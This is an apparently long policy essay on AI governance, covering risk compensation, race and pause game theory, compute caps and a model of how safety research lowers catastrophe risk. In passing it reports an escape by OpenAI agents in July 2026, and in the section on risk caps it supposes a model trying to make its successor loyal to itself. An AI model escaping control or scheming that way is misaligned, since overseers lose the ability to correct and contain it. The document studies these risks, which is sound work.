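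A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the model and opens with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because the companies have used the discovery to build more capable ones. In the model, a safety gain lasts only if companies have reached a "performance boundary", where further capability costs too much to be worth pursuing. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they have no precautions left to relax in response.

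Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement could raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold. The 67% in the table is therefore better read as a warning than as a forecast. Competition would more plausibly offset most of a modest safety gain.

Control may not keep up as computing power gets cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. Safety rises with the computing power used for it (at a rate α), performance does the same (at a rate β), and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve (at a rate θ). When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β.

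For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with a 10% risk doubles its spending on both safety and performance. The risk rises to about 14% if θ is 2 but falls to about 8.5% if θ is 0.5. A control advance that lowers θ keeps helping as AI becomes more capable, whereas one that makes only today's models safer may soon stop helping.

How a developer responds to better control also depends on why it is careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a company that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, perhaps because valuable employees insist on it. If that amount stays fixed, a better method makes the company safer for the same loss of usefulness. But a company that aims for a fixed level of risk will use the whole gain to move faster. When a company announces a better method, it therefore helps to know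 which kind of company it is.

Companies may also change their behaviour when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. A laboratory game is weak evidence about large companies, but it gives some reason to doubt that a developer will keep using a slow control method after a rival pulls ahead.

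### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Safety research can speed up development even if nobody decides to take more risk. RLHF was the main example in 2023, because it made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that safety researchers should almost never do work that advances capability.

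Conjecture was replying to Paul Christiano, who had defended RLHF. He argued that simpler techniques worked nearly as well, that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers contribute only a small part of progress in AI capabilities. He added that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later progress more abrupt. Conjecture answered that small early gains can have large effects when progress compounds, and that the gains would add up if every safety researcher reasoned like Christiano.

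Both arguments depend on how much sooner superintelligence arrives because of the research. If a month of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a project that brings superintelligence two months closer must lower that risk by more than two points to be worthwhile. Christiano's reply seems stronger now than it was in 2023, because companies spend so much more on capability that a typical safety project probably changes the date very little. His reply is weaker for a method that removes a major obstacle to using AI agents.

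*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers report the effects of their work on capability alongside its effects on safety. This would also help with the problem *Safetywashing* (2024) describes, in which companies present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models become more capable, a higher score is poor evidence of a new control method. *Safetywashing* therefore recommends tests whose scores don't simply rise with capability.

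These measurements matter partly because people are bad at judging their own motives. *What just happened?* argues that the boundary between alignment and capability research has eroded, especially within AI companies, where people have strong incentives to believe their work helps with safety.

### When fixing a model removes the warning

A control method can also weaken support for caution by preventing the incidents that make people cautious. The OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. If better training had prevented the escape without making a future superintelligence any safer, the case for slowing down would have been just as strong, but fewer people would have noticed it.

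In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it debate whether to spend money and effort on alignment or on slowing AI down. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate, reports the argument that some alignment work may do more harm than good because it hides evidence of misalignment.

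Better control could do a lot of harm if it prevents a delay that would have reduced risk more. Suppose a series of visible failures would lead governments to impose a two-year delay that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Now suppose a training method prevents those failures and cuts the risk to 15%. If governments therefore never impose the delay, the risk is five percentage points higher than it would have been without the method, even though the method looks like progress.

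According to Barlark, one reply compares holding back alignment work until the last minute to playing chicken with the headlights off. The reply is persuasive because incidents hurt people, governments may ignore them, and researchers who wait for a crisis may not finish in time. Researchers can also give most of the same warning without an incident by publishing what the model did before they fixed it. Some alignment work, such as a test that reveals a hidden goal, itself creates warnings. The argument for holding back applies best to training that removes visible bad behaviour when nobody knows whether it has removed the cause.

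### When a pause serves a state's own interest

People often argue that no government would stop developing superintelligence while its rivals continued. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to challenge this. (Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.)

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. Racing against a state that has paused improves the chance of winning, and improves it more when there is less uncertainty about the technology.

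The result depends mainly on *C*:

- When *C* is low, both states race, even if they would both be better off pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption".
- When *C* is higher, each state wants to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races. This is "Trust".
- When *C* is very high, each state pauses whatever the other does. This is "Safe Harmony".
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. This is "Subversion".

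Better control doesn't change *C*, because human extinction is just as bad however unlikely it is. It lowers the probability of paying *C*, and so the expected cost of racing. The table below uses the paper's formulas for two equally capable states, with *W* at 1 and little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1):

| Situation | Each state joins a mutual pause if *C* is above | Each state pauses alone if *C* is above |
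|---|---|---|
| Racing carries a 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Better control halves the risk without slowing anyone | 4.2 | 20.5 |
| States halve the risk by giving up half their extra speed | 2.5 | 5.9 |

Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. Before the control advance, a mutual pause is stable and worth 0.5 to each. Afterwards, each can do better by breaking the pause, so both race. Racing is worth about 0.24 to each and carries a 7.5% risk of catastrophe that the pause had avoided.

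If the states had already been racing, the same advance would have raised the value of the race from about −0.03 to 0.24. Better control therefore helps states that can't cooperate, but it can ruin an agreement to pause. A government that wants to preserve a pause should try to renegotiate it when control improves, before the other side is tempted to leave.

Governments also act on what they believe about the risk, so if both wrongly believed a new method had halved it, they would abandon the pause and still face the original 15%. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government's *C* is above the threshold.

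The model is too favourable to pausing in one respect, because it includes no downside to a mutual pause. Each state keeps its chance of winning, and the eventual superintelligence is perfectly safe. Counting the people who die during the wait would raise the thresholds, and so would including any danger that remained after the pause.

### Whether unused hardware would pile up

Another argument against pausing is that chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so capability could jump when training resumed. Conjecture quotes a version of this argument, in which slowing down makes it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over because chips and algorithms will have improved. A jump would be particularly bad for control because researchers would skip the intermediate models on which they could have tested whether their methods still worked.

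The size of the jump depends on investment. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same budget buys four times as much after a four-year pause. If companies also keep buying chips, so that their total computing power doubles every year, they would resume with 16 times as much. But if wolajacy is right that a pause would end the investment boom, the jump would be much smaller, so opponents of a pause can't fully rely on both arguments.

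Yudkowsky and Soares would extend the ban to hardware by requiring large collections of advanced chips to be kept where international inspectors can monitor them. Governments could then restart gradually, for example by allowing each new generation only twice the computing power of the last. This would do less to limit better algorithms, which don't have to be kept at a site that inspectors can monitor. Even so, a surplus of chips is a reason to restart carefully rather than to launch a superintelligence that nobody can yet control.

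### Whether one company should pause alone

In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop development regardless of what their rivals do, and that these companies' employees should quit. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition and summarises his argument. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen and objects that stopping alone would ruin the fallback, Plan C.

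Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, sets out Plan C in four steps:

1. Safety-minded companies race ahead to widen their lead over careless ones.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause together.
3. They spend the pause making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Better control makes this plan more attractive, because each month of lead then improves safety more. The race models also partly support it. When the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know one another's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, argues similarly that companies need a lead to take costly precautions, and that a pause by the leaders would let riskier companies catch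 up. But Jensen and colleagues find that while a large enough advantage for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, a small one can make it more likely. The plan may therefore fail if the lead is only a few months.

Vitalik objects that every side can reason this way, since every side thinks it is the good one. If two companies each race for a lead they intend to use for safety, they may both reach superintelligence sooner, with neither ahead. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he favours a pause among the safest companies if governments can't agree on a wider one. Alexander accepts that those companies might fail to agree. This is a serious weakness, because Plan C depends on them cooperating just when the lead is most valuable.

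Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, but expects moderate forms of unilateral stopping to help even then. The effect of quitting AI companies also depends on how many people do it, because if everyone who worries about safety leaves, only the optimists remain. Barlark reports a suggestion from the debate between Herd and cousin_it that fewer than 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies should quit loudly, along with more of the capability staff.

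The most promising proposal is for one leading company to pause, then resume if its rivals don't follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes such a plan, in which the company stops training more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and products. Suppose a one-month trial would lead to a wider pause if rivals followed, reducing the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If they didn't follow, the company would lose a month of its lead, raising the risk by one point. The trial is then worthwhile if the chance that rivals will follow is above about 9%. If better control means that losing a month of lead raises the risk by three points instead, the chance has to be above about 23%.

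Irving warns that a conditional promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do. For example, a rival might announce a pause but keep running small experiments, and the company that made the promise would have to decide whether that counts as a pause.

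## Choosing a rule for the pace of development

Companies in a race will probably interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. A government could reduce this problem by writing a rule beforehand, which would have to specify what happens when control improves. If the rule sets a fixed pace of development, better control makes development safer but no faster, whereas if it sets a fixed level of risk, developers can speed up once they show they have made each step safer.

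### Four options

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in August 2026, sets out four options for the US government:

1. *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. *Minimum shares of computing power.* For example, companies use at least 70% to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
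3. *A delay on the models used for AI research.* Companies may use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. *A cap on risk.* Outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The government requires the company to stay below, for example, 1% a month.

The group would start with a pause because it needs the least preparation, then move to either minimum shares or a delay. It would introduce the cap once competent assessors exist.

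Only the cap speeds up development automatically when control improves. Suppose a company is holding back a model that would raise its risk to 1.5% a month, and a new control method halves that risk. Under the cap, the company can start using the model, while under the other rules nothing changes until officials rewrite the numbers. The cap also restricts development when evidence of danger appears. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the assessors' risk estimate should rise until the company withdraws the model. Minimum shares would slow the company's progress but let it keep using the model.

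A cap allows risk compensation by design, since a company that makes its work safer can speed up until its monthly risk is back at 1%. Total risk can still fall, because the company spends fewer months at that level. But monthly risk doesn't have to fall unless the government lowers the cap as control improves.

The figure of 1% a month comes from a worked example in which assessors think full-speed development would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%, and think a cap could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project admits that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If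 three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%.

### Amodei's principles and their critics

In November 2026 Amodei followed up his call for a slowdown with five principles for legislation, which the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
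- The government or licensed outsiders test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security.

The thresholds make the pace of development depend directly on control. They are the hardest part to write because there is no agreed measure of a "matching" gain.

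The waiting period is a milder version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month delay. According to the proposal as Häggström quotes it, the wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Over six generations of models, that totals 12 to 18 months, compared with 12 weeks under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could continue capability research with their older models. But safety researchers could use each new model while capability researchers waited, which is an advantage if new models make safety research more productive.

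Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company is moving more than 100 further technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Parekh, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but they are experiments that it can end whenever it likes, and Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

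*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that the principles assume good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which Amodei asserts without arguing for it. If he is wrong, companies could obey a law based on all five principles and still build something far too dangerous.

Mowshowitz also criticises the "race to the top", Amodei's hope that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors. Amodei says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, so the company has to race towards superintelligence to set an example. The example doesn't justify the race if even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. The two agree that states should be free to pass laws stricter than any federal one, and that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect companies from liability.

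Their main disagreement is partly about how much danger a few extra months of safety work would remove. Amodei's plan makes sense if the answer is a large part of it. If those months would remove very little, his waiting periods are far too short, and longer ones might not be enough either.

### How safety research turns time into protection

Gan models what a government can promise when it doesn't know how productive safety research is. The government promises a *ceiling* on the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a *deadline* that keeps each stage of development from arriving more than a year later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the country's lead over its rivals.

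The model works as follows:

1. A developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed they get 45%, 50% and 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months.
2. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work). Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its speed, and more capable models speed it up further.
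3. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. Extra computing power has diminishing returns here. If the developer moves everything to safety research, 20 times the usual share, knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast.
4. The *hazard*, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe, is

   λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *h* is the state risk of operating the current model, *k* is the step risk of each gain in capability, and speed is how fast *F* rises. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of risk for the current model and every later one. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

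Productivity determines how quickly *S* grows. Gan treated the AI Futures Project's cap as a year's pause and chose a productivity that fits the project's guess that the cap could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. At this *fitted productivity*, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

### When a government can keep both promises

Gan's ceiling on the hazard is 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. If developers had no safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, and they would have to halve that hazard almost six times to meet it.

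If they used all their computing power for safety research, the halvings would take 17.2 months at the fitted productivity. They have 30 months before the deadline, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. But if research is half as productive, the halvings take more than 34 months, and they cannot keep both promises under any rule. The work fits into 30 months only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

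Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore tests a feasible policy. The developer does only safety research for the first year, while its computing power quadruples, and then follows the original development schedule a year late. Because the developer now has more computing power, development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

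This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether any rule works. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% when development runs at full speed and productivity equals the fitted value. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. It is hard to see how a company would pay its bills during that time.

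Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the version of the policy with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. The developer would then give customers about 39% of its computing power, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%. At twice the fitted productivity, by the same formulas, the developer could stay under the ceiling with no delay if it used about 21% of its computing power for safety throughout.

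An advance that lowers the level of risk also shortens the time needed for safety work. If a new method halved the final model's hazard before any further research, the minimum time would fall from 17.2 months to about 14.2. Doubling research productivity instead would cut it to 8.6. Under a fixed ceiling, both kinds of progress are reasons to go faster. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, faster research can justify a longer wait. A developer that only has to meet a ceiling can stop safety work as soon as it does, even if another month of research would be very valuable. This is a good reason to lower the ceiling when research becomes more productive.

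These numbers all rest on judgements, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, while Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. Starting from 5% would not change the 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, those two values would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, and the five-year cost to customers would rise from 13% to 43%.

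The most questionable assumption is that knowledge gained from the first model protects people equally well from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful by the end, the learn-first policy would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69. So whether control methods extend to stronger systems affects when researchers should do the work, as well as whether it will succeed.

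In most of Gan's cases, it is best to pause at the start. If research becomes three times as productive on the strongest models and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year's pause is about nine months in, a little like Bostrom's plan to build first and then pause. Even then, waiting reduces the final risk only from about 30% to 27%, and it can mean exceeding the ceiling before the pause begins.

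### When slowing down makes things worse

If safety research achieves nothing, moving slowly adds state risk without reducing step risk. The table compares the rules when each delays development by at most a year. It gives the change in catastrophe risk, in percentage points, from 75% at full speed:

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
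| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Delay on models used for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | development never finishes |

Minimum shares do best at the fitted productivity because they move a lot of computing power into safety research from the first day. The delay on research models does badly because it slows development most near the end, when the models already in use are most dangerous. Amodei's waiting period might have some of the same weakness, although it is much shorter, and Gan's model leaves out any benefit from letting safety researchers use new models first.

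A year-long pause near the start lowers the overall risk by 4.7 points, even when research achieves nothing. The first model is fairly safe, so keeping it for an extra year adds only 0.028 to the total hazard. Meanwhile computing power quadruples, so the developer later gets through the most dangerous stages faster, which removes 0.201 from the total. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model in use is already too dangerous by then.

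This benefit comes from the same surplus of chips that opponents of a pause worry about. Gan assumes that rushing through a stage doesn't make each gain in capability more dangerous, while opponents expect that it does. The result shows that a pause could help without any safety progress, but planning on that would be unwise.

The risk ceiling's poor result is more surprising, since it is the rule that responds to control. In the simulation, the developer carries on as usual for 13 months until it reaches the ceiling, then stays there. A developer that spends the first year on safety can obey the same ceiling, at the same productivity, and end with a 2% risk instead of 64.5%. So a ceiling is much safer if companies have to prepare for it early. Gan finds that a minimum share for safety research, taken only from customers, would cut the risk by 29 percentage points without slowing capability.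 The AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety share of 5 to 20% immediately, which seems the easiest part of its proposal to defend.

### How each rule could fail

Nobody can directly observe the risk that a cap is meant to limit, so the AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, the average is about 1.2% and the company has to slow down. If the most worried assessor is replaced by another who says 0.5%, the average drops to 0.4% although the company is no safer. Companies would have a strong incentive to seek that replacement. The AI Futures Project expects them to put pressure on assessors, and says it is hard to build an institution that can resist.

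Governments could also abuse the estimates by finding excessive risk at a company they dislike. Minimum shares are harder to abuse this way because the same percentages apply to every company and cheating leaves clearer evidence. A monthly cap may also give companies little reason to pay for alignment research that will matter only in later years.

Minimum shares have a different weakness because companies can describe capability research as safety research, and much research is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count towards the safety share. A company that used the share to improve its models would then be paying for work that its competitors got for free.

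This solution is clever, but a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a 5% share, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share only once it was producing more safety than capability. The risk ceiling also works less well if safety and capability research overlap. When a fifth of safety computing power also advances capability, Gan's ceiling raises the risk by 23.9 points instead of lowering it by 10.5, because the developer can't move all its spare computing power to safety without speeding up again.

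A pause is simpler to check, but companies could still weaken its effect by stockpiling training data beforehand and continuing to find ways to run existing models more efficiently. A delay on research models requires auditors to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Exempting safety work would be sensible, but it would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety work from capability work.

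Any of these rules can also delay development for longer than the American lead over China lasts. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns so much from their models and methods. At half the fitted productivity, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months, so the government would have to give up either the ceiling or the lead. The AI Futures Project would relax the cap if China accelerated, so companies might be allowed to take the greatest risks when the race was closest.

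Its longer-term answer is *AI 2040: Plan A*, an international agreement that could delay superintelligence by years, and potentially decades. Under Plan A, countries would make all AI research public and modify data centres to run existing models but not train new ones. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in case the agreement collapses and leaves countries with a surplus of unused chips. In Gan's model, allowing five years of delay instead of one would lower the minimum productivity from 0.57 to about 0.22, so the two promises could hold even if safety research proved disappointing.

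An international agreement would require the United States and China to agree on auditors, and inspectors would have to find computing power hidden outside it. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic American rule could come first and provide useful practice. China might also follow the American example, and slower American progress would leave China less to copy.

### What a conditional rule should state in advance

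Anthropic's six-week delay leaves most of the conditions for ending it unspecified. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by January. There is a date, but Anthropic chooses the evidence, judges it and decides how much is enough. A law could do better by specifying the date, the evidence required, who judges it and how much is enough before anyone knows which company the law will constrain.

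Developers should have to submit test results for the complete system, including unreleased models, before they use a model to build its successor. Good test results may not predict behaviour when more is at stake, so the rule should also require evidence of how productive safety research is. A developer could record its failure rates, predict how far six months of safety work will reduce them, and then check whether the improvement holds in the next model. If it doesn't, the research is less productive than it looked, and a schedule that relied on the improvement should change.

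The company developing the AI shouldn't choose, pay or dismiss the people who assess it. The rule also needs a way to settle disagreements among the assessors. Averaging their risk estimates lets two confident assessors outweigh a worried one, while giving each assessor a veto could block development indefinitely. One compromise is to use the average but require the assessors to publish the highest estimate and respond to the reasons behind it.

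The threshold should be a number with a review date. If better control is meant to allow both faster development and lower risk, the rule could lower a 1% monthly cap on assessed risk by half a percentage point whenever a new method cuts that risk by more than half. The rule should also state whether a rival's progress can raise the cap, by how much, and who has to approve the change.

After a failed test, the company should stop using the model to develop its successor, move a stated share of its computing power to safety research, and face tests it hasn't seen before. A missed deadline should count as a failure, because otherwise delay would be the easiest way to avoid failing. If officials can override the result because a rival is about to catch up, they should have to state the risk they are accepting and set an end date for the override.
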